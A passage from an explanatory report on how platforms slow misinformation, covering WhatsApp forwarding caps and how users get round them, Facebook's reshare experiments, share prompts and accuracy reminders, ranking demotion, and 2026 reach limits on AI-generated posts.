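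The length of the delay depends on the country. When Melo and colleagues used the timing of real shares, a rumour under the cap of five reached 60% of Indian users within 200 minutes. In Brazil it took about two days to reach half of users, and in Indonesia it took more than two weeks to reach 80%. The Indian groups contained more automated, spam-like posting, which probably explains the difference.

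The simulation may understate the effect of caps because it is based on public political groups, which connect strangers and are probably much better at spreading rumours than family chats. It may also overstate the effect because it treats the cap as the total number of groups a user can reach, whereas a real user can forward the same message repeatedly. The simulation predates the one-chat limit, so it doesn't test the present rules. Melo and colleagues suggested that WhatsApp temporarily restrict forwarding for suspect users and content, especially during elections. That would be difficult because WhatsApp can't see what the messages contain.

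### Getting round the cap

The easiest workaround is to forward a message, go back and forward it again. When WhatsApp announced the first limits, Poynter (2018) expected users to do this, and MacRumors (2020) noted that the one-chat rule still permitted mass forwarding but made it much more laborious. Sending a message to 20 chats takes one action with a cap of 20, four with a cap of five, and 20 with a cap of one. The extra steps are probably enough to discourage someone who is only mildly interested, but they won't discourage a paid campaigner, let alone an automated program.

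Another workaround is to send the content as a new message, which resets the counter. According to Poynter, fact-checkers in Brazil had seen people do this by July 2018, saving pictures and videos to their phones and sending them as original messages. Gadgets 360 pointed out that users can do the same with text by copying and pasting it. The counter records only the length of one chain of forwards, so each new copy starts at zero. Anyone with a generative AI tool can also send each group a slightly different version, so that no version builds up a long chain.

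Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Break the Chain*, found that much heavily forwarded media also circulates in copies that escape WhatsApp's one-chat limit. They examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil and looked for media that appeared more than once. Of the duplicated content that WhatsApp had flagged as forwarded many times, 59% also appeared without the flag, and the limit doesn't apply to unflagged copies. Some of these copies may be innocent, since two people can upload the same video independently, but they concluded that users could easily bypass the restrictions on purpose.

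Loughborough University's *Misinformation on Personal Messaging* reports that few of the 2,000 people surveyed in Britain understood forwarding labels as a sign of possible misinformation, so a missing label probably matters less as a warning.

### What still goes viral with the caps in place

Liu and colleagues collected messages from private groups in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh between October 2023 and June 2024, years after the caps took effect. About 3,500 people agreed to share data from 5,953 of their groups, which contained 5.16 million messages. About 1.5% had a forwarding count of five or more. A professional fact-checker examined 2,019 viral items from the first three months and classified 401 as misinformation, 111 as hate speech and 116 as propaganda. Another 1,149 were ordinary material such as greetings, advertisements, local news and religious messages. A cap that reduced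 all viral messages equally would therefore block nearly three ordinary items for each piece of misinformation.

In practice, though, the harmful messages spread further. Liu and colleagues could see when an item appeared in a group but not where it had come from, so they inferred the likely paths from the timing. They then estimated the full cascade, assuming that their sample covered 2% of the groups. On average, misinformation passed from each group to 3.68 others and continued for 4.86 steps, compared with 3.47 groups and 4.77 steps for ordinary viral messages. These small differences compound with each step. Raising the number of groups to the power of the number of steps gives about 560 groups in the last step for misinformation and about 380 for ordinary viral messages. After accounting for group sizes, the researchers estimated that harmful messages of all three kinds reached nearly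 twice as many people as other viral ones.

The study's comparison is more trustworthy than its absolute numbers. It put messages that WhatsApp had marked as never forwarded at 4.47 steps, which is implausibly deep unless people were copying them by hand on a huge scale. The study has no data from before the caps, so it can't show how much they reduced the spread, but it does show that harmful messages can travel far despite them.

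The delay a cap creates is useful only if somebody uses the time. Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2024), in *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, found little sign that group members do. They examined 1,391 messages labelled "Forwarded many times", which users in India, Indonesia and Colombia had donated from private groups. Misinformation made up more than 25% of the messages in India, 30% in Indonesia and 10% in Colombia. Members challenged false claims in only a handful of cases, and false stories often kept circulating after fact-checkers had debunked them. The samples were small and unrepresentative (the Indian one came from 31 Hindu men in a single village), but they suggest that any correction has to come from outside the group, for example from the press or the police. In a case like the kidnapping rumours, a few extra hours could give the police time to reach a village.

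### Newer caps target strangers and spam

WhatsApp's recent limits restrict unsolicited messages. In October 2025 it began testing a monthly cap on unanswered messages, according to MacRumors' *WhatsApp Testing Message Limits to Combat Spam* (2025). A message stops counting towards the cap once the recipient answers. The company said average users were unlikely to reach the cap, according to Engadget's *WhatsApp will test a monthly cap on messages ignored by recipients*. By October 2026 some users could start only 150 new chats a month, though existing chats didn't count towards the limit, according to the Colombian newspaper El Pilón's *¿Podría usted quedarse sin enviar mensajes en WhatsApp?*.

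Businesses have much higher limits. Since October 2025, all the phone numbers in a company's portfolio have shared one limit, according to Meta's *Upcoming changes to messaging limits*, so a company can no longer multiply its allowance by registering more numbers. This shared limit is easy to apply because businesses tell Meta which numbers are theirs.

Limits on new chats are better suited to scams than to rumours. A scammer has to contact many strangers, most of whom never reply. A cap of 150 new chats a month makes this expensive, because an operator would need 10,000 accounts to approach 1.5 million people in a month. A false rumour spreads between people who already know each other, in existing chats, so the cap hardly affects it.

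### Removing the share button from long chains

A social network can also limit sharing by depth, meaning how many reshares separate a user from the original post. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of internal documents in 2021, supported a rule of this kind. If one person posts something, a second reshares it and a third reshares that, the next person to see it would have no working share button and would have to copy and paste the post to pass it on.

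In internal memos that The Wall Street Journal described in September 2021, Facebook researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Haugen told a committee of the British Parliament the following month that the copy-and-paste rule would reduce misinformation as much as Facebook's programme of outside fact-checking. Her comparison rests on company research that outsiders could not repeat, and the size of the reduction it implies depends on how much the fact-checking programme achieved. Facebook did not adopt the rule as a general policy.

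A depth limit is attractive because it leaves most everyday sharing alone and mainly affects posts that have already travelled well beyond the author's own circle. Suppose that removing the share button after people have passed a post on twice halves any further sharing. By the cascade formula, each initial viewer then leads to 1 + R + R²/(1 − R′) viewers in all, where R is the normal reproduction number and R′ the reduced one. For a post with an R of 0.9, the total falls from 10 to about 3.4. For an ordinary post with an R of 0.3, it falls from 1.43 to 1.41, less than 2%, whereas halving sharing from the start would cut it by about 18%.

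A cap on resharing does much less against a post that starts with a large audience. If an account with five million followers publishes a fake, most viewers may see it before anyone has shared it twice. The cap would also slow true and urgent posts that travel through long chains, such as flood warnings and appeals for missing people.

### Removing reshares altogether

In 2020 Facebook let outside academics test a far more drastic measure than a cap, which was to remove all reshared posts from some users' feeds. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned about 23,000 consenting American users to either the normal feed or one without reshares for three months around the presidential election.

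The change substantially reduced the amount of political news people saw, including news from untrustworthy sources. They clicked and reacted less overall, and they clicked on partisan news less often. They also knew less about the news, although Guess and colleagues were unsure how far this would hold for all Facebook users. People had evidently been getting real news from reshares along with the unreliable material. The fall in clicks and reactions helps explain why a company that sells advertising might be reluctant to limit sharing.

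Political attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* recounts similar results from two related experiments by the same collaboration, one that reduced posts from like-minded sources and one that showed posts in chronological order. Guess said in a Princeton SPIA statement (2023) that platform features strongly shape what people see, but that the researchers had found limited evidence of effects on attitudes or on behaviour off the platform.

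There are several plausible reasons for this. Three months is a short time to change opinions people have held for years, and during a presidential campaign they also hear about politics from television, friends and other websites. The users lost both reliable and unreliable news, so any effects may have partly cancelled out. Most people also see little false news. Liu and colleagues cite a study of Twitter during the 2016 election in which 1% of users encountered 80% of the false information. Even a large effect on such a small minority could disappear in an average across all users.

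The experiment also changed the feeds of only a tiny fraction of Facebook's users. Those users' friends still saw reshares, talked about them and posted in response to them, and publishers still had an incentive to write stories that people would share. If Facebook had removed reshares for everyone, posts would have spread differently and publishers might have changed what they produced. An experiment that assigns individuals to different feeds cannot measure either effect, or how much a cap would shrink a cascade.

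The result is fairly good evidence that cutting reshares for a few months would not make individual voters less polarised. It is much less relevant to deceptive fakes in a crisis, which can cause harm without changing anyone's political views. Someone who believes a fabricated video of a bank run for one afternoon might withdraw their savings, and the mobs in India only had to believe a rumour for long enough to act on it.

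## Do prompts before sharing stop people passing on false content?

Prompts stop some people, though fewer in everyday use than in surveys. In surveys and in platforms' own tests, the better prompts cut the sharing of false or doubtful posts by roughly 10% to 50%. Two large field tests of accuracy reminders found cuts of about 3% to 6%. Unlike a hard cap, a prompt does not stop anyone determined to share a post, and it hardly slows automated accounts.

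Platforms have tried pauses, accuracy prompts and warnings, which are meant to work in different ways. A pause adds a step, such as an extra click, which puts some people off sharing and gives others a moment to think. An accuracy prompt reminds people to consider whether news is true, but gives no information about the post they are sharing. The idea is that most people would rather not spread falsehoods but aren't thinking about accuracy when they share. A warning gives information about that particular post, for example that fact-checkers could not confirm it. A platform can show a pause or an accuracy prompt on any post, but it can only warn people about posts it has already identified, and identifying a new AI-generated clip may take hours.

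### Twitter's extra steps in 2020

In June 2020 Twitter began testing a prompt for people who tried to retweet an article they had not opened on the site. Twitter reminded them that headlines don't tell the full story, but still let them retweet. People who saw the prompt opened articles 40% more often, and the number who opened an article before retweeting it rose by 33%, according to TNW (2020). Some then decided not to retweet, but Twitter did not say how many, or whether the articles they dropped were false. This kind of prompt also does little against a fabricated video, because most people will have watched it before they share it.

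Twitter went further on 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election. Pressing the retweet button now opened a box for an optional comment. Twitter (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets, which carry a comment, rose by 26%. Total sharing fell by 20%. These figures imply that quote tweets had made up only about 6% of sharing, so Twitter lost more than ten retweets for every quote tweet it gained.

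Twitter had hoped that people would add their own thoughts, but 45% of the additional quote tweets contained a single word, and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. It concluded that the quote tweet box had not added context and restored the ordinary retweet button on 16 December 2020. It kept the prompts to read articles before retweeting them, which it said led to more informed sharing, according to 9to5Mac.

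Twitter acknowledged that the quote box had slowed misleading posts only by reducing sharing in general. *Sharing News Left and Right* (Ershov and Morales, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets. Retweets of these outlets fell by over 15% on average, and the fall was no larger, and if anything smaller, for outlets with poor ratings for factual accuracy. Liberal outlets lost about 20% of their retweets and conservative outlets only 5%, apparently because conservative users were more likely to ignore the box. Visits from Twitter to the outlets' websites also fell, again more for liberal outlets.

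Because Twitter changed the button for everyone at once, just before an election, other events could have affected these figures. But Ershov and Morales found a similar gap in tweets by college football teams, which lost fewer retweets if their colleges were in mainly Republican counties. This makes election news a less likely explanation. A design that treats every post alike can evidently still affect one political side more than the other.

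### Facebook's notice on links about COVID-19

*Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks* (Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues, 2022) describes a notice that Facebook showed only on certain kinds of post, including those about COVID-19 or vaccines, news more than 90 days old, and articles that outside fact-checkers had rated as misinformation. When a user pressed "Share" on one of these posts, a box opened with a short message and two buttons, "Continue" and "Go back".

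The researchers, who worked at Facebook, tested the notice only on links that mentioned COVID-19. Software identified these links by matching text in several languages. The notice directed people to Facebook's COVID-19 information page and gave some basic facts about the linked website, but did not say whether the linked content was true. Facebook randomly divided users into two equal groups and showed the notice to one.

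People who saw the notice cancelled 45.82% of their shares, but they pressed "Go back" in only 4.51% of cases. The other cancellations came from clicking outside the box, which some people may have done just to close it. The paper does not report how many of them then tried to share again, so the notice may have prevented fewer than 45.82% of shares.

The more important result is what people in the group with the notice went on to see, compared with the other group:

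| Links | Change in all views | Change in views of confirmed misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| All links | −0.44% | −5.25% |
| Health links | −1.53% | −12.90% |

Most links never triggered the notice, and links about COVID-19 probably made up a much larger proportion of misinformation than of links in general. A notice that deterred people equally from true and false COVID-19 links would therefore still reduce misinformation by a larger percentage, so these figures don't establish that the notice put people off false links about twelve times as much as true ones. Looking only at health links makes the comparison fairer, but the question remains open because the paper gives no separate figure for true links about COVID-19.

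The experiment may also understate how much the notice could help if everyone saw it. Like Facebook's experiment with reshares, it assigned people to groups individually, so comparing the groups misses most of the benefit to the friends of someone who cancels a share.

In January 2025 Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it would end its partnership with outside fact-checkers and use crowd-written notes instead, as Glauser recounts. Without fact-checkers' ratings, Facebook would need another way to decide which articles should carry a misinformation notice. It could still base notices on a post's topic or age.

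### Warnings about unverified posts

Fact-checkers often cannot tell whether a video is genuine, and AI-generated video makes this problem more common. TikTok announced a prompt for such cases in February 2021. It would put a banner on videos that its fact-checkers had examined without reaching a conclusion, and anyone who tried to share one would see a reminder that the content was unverified and could choose "cancel" or "share anyway". Axios' *TikTok will prompt users when videos are flagged as misleading* (2021) reports that TikTok removed videos its fact-checkers found to be false, so those did not get the prompt.

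TikTok (2021) reported that, in a test, viewers shared the flagged videos at a 24% lower rate and liked them 7% less. Kristen Berman, whose consulting firm Irrational Labs helped design the prompt, told Gizmodo that misinformation often puts people in an emotional "hot state" in which they react on impulse. The question "Are you sure you want to share this video?" is meant to interrupt that reaction.

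Engadget reported that TikTok also kept flagged videos out of other users' For You pages, its main recommendation feed. Combining the two measures makes sense, because reducing shares does little while the platform still recommends the video. The 24% figure does not show how many false videos the prompt stopped, since some unverified claims turn out to be true. The prompt also cannot appear until a fact-checker has looked at the video, and many people may have shared it by then.

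Twitter used a similar warning during the 2020 election for tweets it had labelled potentially misleading. It credited the warning with a 29% fall in quote tweets of those tweets, according to MPR News' *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* (2020). Twitter was changing several other things at the time, including the retweet button, so the warning may not explain the whole fall.

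### Reminding people about accuracy

The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, with colleagues, have done much of the research on accuracy prompts. They started from a survey in which people rated true headlines as much more accurate than false ones, but whether a headline was true made little difference to whether they would share it. Most also said it was important to share only accurate news. The researchers concluded that people were willing to share false headlines because they were distracted rather than dishonest.

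If that is right, even a reminder with no information about the post should help. Epstein, Berinsky and colleagues (2021), a team that included Pennycook and Rand, tested several reminders shown to people just before they decided which COVID-19 headlines to share. In one, people judged the accuracy of an unrelated headline, and in another they read a few tips on digital literacy. Several of the reminders made people more selective about what they shared.

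Pennycook and Rand's group pooled 20 of its own experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by 10%. The effect was about as large for political headlines as for those about COVID-19. The group included every relevant study it had run between 2017 and 2020, whatever the outcome. Still, these were one group's experiments, and what people say they would share in a survey may differ from what they do share.

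Calianos, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, also found that a reminder could modestly improve people's ability to tell true news from false. *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders* found that, in a more realistic feed that mixed news with social posts, prompts improved the quality of the news people shared without changing how they shared social posts or what they liked. Platforms worried about losing activity would presumably welcome that result.

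In the largest field tests, described in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, Lin, Garro and colleagues showed Facebook and Twitter users ads that encouraged them to think about accuracy. The Facebook test involved 33 million people. Among those who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the probability of sharing any in the hour after the ad fell by 2.6%, so for every 1,000 who would otherwise have shared some, about 974 still did. The Twitter test drew on data from more than 157,000 users, who received three ads a day for over a week. Among active users who had shared low-quality content before, the probability of doing so again fell by 3.7% to 6.3%.

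Small effects like these can add up over a chain of shares. For a post with a reproduction number of 0.9, cutting everyone's sharing by 2.6% would lower the total audience from 10 viewers for each initial one to about 8.1. This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes a permanent change in everyone's behaviour, and the 2.6% drop was measured in the hour after a single ad.

Some researchers doubt that accuracy prompts change real behaviour at all, which seems too strong, because Lin and colleagues measured what people actually shared. They also doubt that the effect outlasts a single session, and here the evidence is less clear. The Facebook test covered only one hour, and the people in the Twitter test kept receiving ads, so neither shows what happens once the reminders stop. The Prosocial Design Network, which reviews evidence on the design of online platforms, counted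 more than 250 papers on reducing misinformation, but it found far fewer that tested something a platform could reasonably use or that ran outside a survey.

An ad is also easy to scroll past, whereas a survey participant reads the prompt just before choosing. A reminder attached to the share button would be harder to miss and might work better than the ads. Lin told Glauser that other kinds of accuracy prompt could have a much larger effect if they reached more people over a longer time.

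### Do prompts suppress true posts as well?

Some prompts do, and their wording matters a good deal. Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, compared several prompts during the 2022 US midterm campaign. They showed 3,501 American Twitter users four political tweets, two true and two false, and asked whether they wanted to retweet one of them. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

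| What participants saw before sharing | Shared a false tweet | Shared a true tweet | False tweets as a proportion of those shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 30% | 48% |
| An extra confirmation click | 24% | About 30% | 45% |
| A reminder that a lot of false news circulates on social media | 17% | 38% | 30% |
| An offer of fact-checks of the two false tweets | 14% | 22% | 39% |
| Questions about the accuracy and political slant of each tweet | 14% | About 30% | 32% |

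The reminder worked best overall. It cut sharing of false tweets by about two fifths, increased sharing of true ones and hardly changed the total number of retweets. The offer of fact-checks cut sharing of false tweets slightly more, but it also made people less likely to share true tweets, which nobody had questioned.

The design probably exaggerates the benefit to true tweets. Participants could retweet only one of the four, so someone who decided against sharing a false tweet might pick a true one instead. In a real feed, people can share as many posts as they like, and a prompt that stops someone from sharing a false post doesn't replace it with a true one.

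The extra click had little effect in this experiment, but results for pauses vary. *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts* (Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev, 2022) found that each additional click substantially reduced sharing among French Facebook users who were shown false statements by a far-right party during the 2019 European election campaign. The statements were all false, so the result does not show whether the clicks would also have reduced sharing of true ones, though Twitter's quote box suggests that they might.

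Guriev and colleagues also used a mathematical model of sharing to work out why the prompts worked. They worked mainly by making people care more about their reputation for sharing reliable information, and by making sharing more of a nuisance. Changes in what people believed about the tweets explained almost none of the effect, even when the prompt offered a fact-check. If the prompts do depend on reputation, they should do less to restrain anonymous accounts with no reputation to protect, although the experiment did not test this.

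A prompt that suppresses some true posts can still improve the mix of what people see. Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation*, give the example of a user who shares 20% of the true posts they see and 10% of the false ones. If they see equal numbers of each, a third of what they share is false. If a prompt lowers both rates by five percentage points, to 15% and 5%, the gap between the rates stays the same, but the false share falls to a quarter.

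The improvement grows with each round of sharing. At the original rates, true posts would outnumber false ones by 8 to 1 after three rounds. At the lower rates, the ratio would be 27 to 1, but a true post's chance of getting through all three rounds would fall by 58%. That loss may be acceptable as a way to reduce false political news, but not when the true post is a flood warning.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested prompts of this kind on 1,668 people recruited online. Asking participants whether a headline was accurate made them less willing to share false headlines and, to a smaller extent, true ones. Asking them to write down their reasons reduced sharing further and again raised the ratio of true to false headlines shared. Adding a checklist of possible reasons did not improve results further. Participants only said what they would share, and users of a real app might not be willing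 to write an explanation every time.

### Do people learn to click through?

Facebook's experiment gives fairly clear evidence that prompts before sharing stop people passing on false content. Among people who saw the notice at least ten times, the proportion of shares they cancelled was 25 percentage points lower at the tenth notice than at the first. The rate levelled off at around the fifth notice, which Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues took as a sign that the notice stays useful after the novelty has gone.

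That is only partly reassuring, because people who see such a notice ten times share a lot of links about COVID-19, and they are the people a platform would most want to influence. The paper also doesn't show whether the reduction in misinformation lasted as people got used to the notice. The decline in cancellations would be welcome if people had mainly stopped cancelling shares of true links, but it is just as possible that they had stopped reading the notice.

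One response is to show prompts on only a small, random fraction of shares. This would bother people less but also stop fewer posts directly, so the prompts would have to change how people behave when they don't see one.

Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2025) propose a short quiz in *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation*. Occasionally and at random, people about to like or share a post would have to answer a question about the platform's rules, such as how it defines misinformation. Because the selection is random, the platform would not need to judge the post first.

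Jahn and colleagues explored the idea with a simulation in a 2023 preprint, *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*. Each of the 1,000 simulated users sees the 15 latest posts from the accounts they follow. At each turn, a user is equally likely to write a new post or reshare an existing one. Every post has separate scores, from 0 to 1, for quality and for how engaging it is, and users normally prefer to reshare the more engaging posts. Friction blocks a proportion of reshares at random. A user whose reshare is blocked may learn to choose later posts by quality instead.

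Without learning, friction reduced the number of posts but did not improve their average quality. With learning, blocking 10% of reshares raised average quality to about 0.41 if users applied the lesson half the time, and to 0.47, an increase of more than a third, if they always did. Blocking more than 10% brought no further gain, and very high friction lowered quality because it stopped users from sharing the better posts they had learned to choose.

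Much of this result follows from the simulation's assumptions. Friction that applies equally to good and bad posts is unlikely to improve average quality. The simulation also assumes that a quiz can teach people to recognise quality, which is the main question to be tested. A single prompt can influence a simulated user's choices for the rest of the run, so even rare prompts eventually affect almost everyone. Real users may forget the lesson within days, and knowing how a platform defines misinformation may not help them recognise a realistic synthetic video.

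A field experiment could test all this by comparing people who get the quiz with people who don't. In November 2025 the researchers said this was their next step, and that they would use a simulated platform if no large company would work with them (University of Copenhagen, *Small digital frictions can slow the spread of misinformation*, 2025).

### Rewarding trust instead of likes

One of the main reasons people share false posts is that interesting posts earn likes whether or not they are true, and quizzes and reminders don't change that. In a survey of social media users, 51% agreed that they would reshare something potentially inaccurate if they thought their network would find it engaging. People who share often can also start doing it out of habit, without thinking much about each post, which might explain why reminders wear off.

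Some behavioural scientists therefore want platforms to add a Trust button, so users can reward one another for being reliable. In simulated Facebook feeds, participants gave trusts more often to accurate posts than to inaccurate ones, even when the accurate posts went against their politics. Those who received trusts for accurate posts then shared more accurate posts, including dull ones, and less misinformation. This effect was stronger after 80 posts than after 16, whereas the effect of Facebook's notice weakened with repetition.

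No major platform had adopted the button by early 2026, and a simulated feed doesn't include people who would try to abuse the button. An operator with thousands of accounts could use them to mark its own posts as trusted. Users also press the button based on whether a post seems credible, so a convincing synthetic video might collect many trusts before anyone showed it was fake.

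## What does lowering a post in the ranking achieve?

Demotion can sharply cut a post's audience among people who don't follow its author, but it often has much less effect among those who do. Platforms have reported reductions of 40% to 80%, though they measured different things, and evidence from outside the platforms mostly suggests smaller effects. Demotion requires no action from users, so they can't learn to click past it as they can with a prompt. It works only if the platform picks the right posts early enough.

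According to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*, LinkedIn says that editors label thousands of posts as generic or original, usually with several people judging each post. A machine-learning model trained on these examples then flags new posts with the same patterns. LinkedIn leaves flagged posts online but reduces their reach, often so far that only the author's direct contacts see them. On other platforms, the flag may come from a fact-checker, a user's report or a signal embedded in the file.

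A platform can act on a flag by multiplying the post's ranking score by a number below 1, or by making the post ineligible for recommendation.

### How far a penalty moves a post

Suppose a post has the highest score in someone's feed, and every other post scores 2% less than the one above it. If the platform halves the top post's score, it drops to 35th place, and someone who scrolls through 30 posts won't see it. But if each post scores 10% less than the one above, the same penalty only moves the post to seventh place, and that person will still see it.

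| Cut in the top post's score | New place if scores fall 2% per place | New place if scores fall 10% per place |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12th | 3rd |
| 50% | 35th | 7th |
| 90% | 114th | 22nd |

Halving a post's score can remove nearly all of its audience or hardly any, depending on what other posts are available to show. A fixed penalty is also weakest against the posts that people find most engaging. If a sensational fake scores 300 and the next-best post scores 100, halving the fake's score to 150 still leaves it in first place.

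Making a post ineligible for recommendation does not change followers' feeds, so its effect depends on how much of the author's audience comes from recommendations. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* explains that a separate AI system chooses the suggested posts on Instagram.

For example, a small account might get 1,000 views from followers and 9,000 from recommendations, while a large one gets 50,000 from followers and 10,000 from recommendations. Losing eligibility for recommendations costs the small account 90% of its views and the large account 17%. Sharing doesn't change these percentages if followers and strangers share at the same rate, because it multiplies both audiences equally. The smaller effect on popular accounts is a serious weakness, because the AI-generated misinformation that Drolsbach and colleagues studied on X came from accounts with an average of nearly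 600,000 followers.

### What earlier demotions achieved

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, which it called "borderline", or that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples included fake miracle cures and claims that the earth is flat. YouTube trained its software on human evaluators' ratings of videos. The videos stayed online, and people could still find them through searches and subscriptions. That December, YouTube reported that the time Americans spent watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by 70% on average.

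Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) measured the change from outside the company in *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos*. They repeatedly collected the videos YouTube recommended after videos from more than 1,000 popular news and information channels, and used a classifier to identify conspiracy videos. By early 2020, YouTube was recommending conspiracy videos about 40% less often than when it announced the change.

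The two figures could both be right. YouTube measured viewing time, whereas Faddoul and colleagues counted recommendations, which they collected without logging in and so without a personal viewing history. YouTube's "borderline" category also covered more than conspiracy theories. But outsiders couldn't check the 70% figure, and it covers only viewing that came from recommendations of unfamiliar channels' videos. If those recommendations had supplied 30% of the total viewing time for borderline videos, a 70% fall would have reduced that total by 21%.

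As well as penalising single posts, Facebook reduced the reach of everything from pages, groups and websites that repeatedly shared material fact-checkers had rated false. In *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions*, Vincent, Théro and Shabayek (2022) used fact-checkers' ratings to identify groups and websites that should have received this penalty. Engagement per post or article fell significantly after a group or website had published two or more false links. This is fairly good evidence that Facebook enforced the policy. It is less clear how much the penalty reduced reach, because the researchers could see reactions, comments and shares but not views.

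A big advantage of an account-level penalty is that it already applies when the account posts its next falsehood, before any fact-checker has seen the post. But the penalty also reduces the reach of the account's true posts.

Facebook's own figure for single posts was higher. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in 2018 that posts rated false lost 80% of their future views on average. That figure excludes views before the rating, which commonly took more than three days, according to a company email that BuzzFeed News published in 2017. An ordinary Facebook post, with a half-life of 105 minutes, has practically no future views left by then. The penalty would mainly have reduced the spread of links that people kept posting.

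A software fault that began in October 2021 gave some idea of demotion's effect across the whole platform. According to an internal document that The Verge reported on in March 2022, Facebook's feed had intermittently promoted posts it should have demoted, and views of misinformation rose by as much as 30% worldwide. If turning demotion off raises views by 30%, turning it back on lowers them by about 23%. That is far less than 80%, presumably because people see many false posts before anyone rates them. Meta said the fault had no meaningful long-term effect on its figures.

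### What Meta gave up in 2025

When Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking programme, it also said it would stop demoting posts that fact-checkers had rated. It replaced the full-screen warnings on those posts with a less obtrusive label. The penalty for repeat offenders depended on the same ratings, so it lost its basis in the United States too. The programme ended in April 2025, and Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the crowd-written notes replacing it would carry no penalties.

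Meta made another cut that attracted less attention. Its software had been demoting posts it predicted might break the company's rules, and Kaplan wrote that Meta was ending most of these demotions and would require more confidence for the rest. The change probably spared many harmless posts, but it also meant that an American user's feed could rank a false but permitted post purely by how engaging it was.

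### The return of reach limits, for AI content

In 2026 several platforms began to limit posts because of how they were made or because they looked mass-produced. Most of these rules don't depend on whether a post is true.

| Platform | What triggers the penalty | What the author loses | Does an AI label prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat (July 2026) | A video made entirely with AI | Recommendation in Spotlight | No |
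| LinkedIn (by August 2026) | A generic post with little original thought | Most reach beyond direct contacts | No, because the test is originality |
| YouTube (reworded July 2026) | Mass-produced videos, or AI "experts" on sensitive topics | Income for the channel | Labels don't affect eligibility for income |
| Instagram (August 2026) | An unlabelled profile built around an AI-generated person | Recommendation | Yes |
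| Instagram and Facebook (December 2026) | Unlabelled realistic images, video or audio | Recommendation | Yes |

Snapchat has the simplest rule. Snap announced in *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* that, from July, "wholly AI-generated videos" would no longer be eligible for recommendation in Spotlight, its public feed of short videos. People can still upload them, and videos edited with Snapchat's own AI tools remain eligible. Engadget's *Snapchat is cracking down on AI slop in Spotlight* quotes guidelines that favour human-made videos over wholly AI-generated ones "created outside of Snapchat", even when the creator discloses the use of AI. PPC Land points out that Snap has not defined how much AI editing makes a filmed video count as AI-generated.

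This approach suits slop well, because it limits the whole category without anyone having to judge each video. It also limits good animation and obvious jokes. Admitting to AI use doesn't help an author and may make the video easier to catch, so people have a reason to hide it. Snap therefore has to rely on detection, which it admits is imperfect. Snap has not published how many videos the rule affects.

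Snap has been less consistent about which content it pays for. In April 2026 it deleted a line that had made "formulaic or unoriginal template-based content" ineligible for payment, along with its only mention of AI tools (Duong, 2026, *Snapchat lowers its standards for monetising content*). Three months later it stopped recommending much of the content that the deletion might have made eligible.

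LinkedIn limits the reach of generic posts, but says people may use AI to express their own ideas. The Next Web reports that LinkedIn's system correctly flagged generic posts 94% of the time in early tests, but that the company gave no figures for false positives, which are original posts flagged by mistake. Even a low false positive rate could mean that many of the restricted posts are original. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 posts are generic. A system that catches 94% of them flags 188. If it also wrongly flags 6% of the other 800, it restricts another 48, so about one in five restricted posts is original.

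On 30 July 2026 LinkedIn also gave users a "seems like AI slop" button. Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*, reports that they clicked it more than a million times in two weeks. Hari Srinivasan, the company's chief product officer, reported in August that views of content LinkedIn classified as AI slop had fallen by 40% in a few weeks.

That figure depends on LinkedIn's own classifier. The company has singled out the "it's not X, it's Y" sentence pattern as a sign of formulaic AI writing, so people may learn to avoid it when they write posts. Views of flagged posts would then fall even if people were still reading as much generic text as before. TechSpot adds that LinkedIn hasn't said whether the total volume of AI-generated content is falling. The detection company Pangram estimated in July that more than 40% of LinkedIn's long posts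 were written entirely by AI. *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?* (Shibu, 2026) reports that LinkedIn disputes such estimates. A post written by AI also need not be generic by LinkedIn's definition.

YouTube's rule limits what channels earn rather than how many people they reach, though it is often grouped with these measures. Under the policy, which YouTube renamed "inauthentic content" in July 2025, channels cannot earn money from mass-produced or repetitive videos, including AI-generated ones that follow a generic template and add nothing of the creator's own. A channel can lose all its income because of some of its videos. Reviewers can't watch everything, so they may concentrate on a channel's main theme and its newest and most-viewed videos.

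In July 2026 YouTube renamed the policy again, to "generic or repetitive content", and added examples without changing the rules, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026). The new examples include AI characters that pose as human experts on health, law, finance or politics, and realistic footage that tricks viewers into believing a celebrity has died or a natural disaster has happened.

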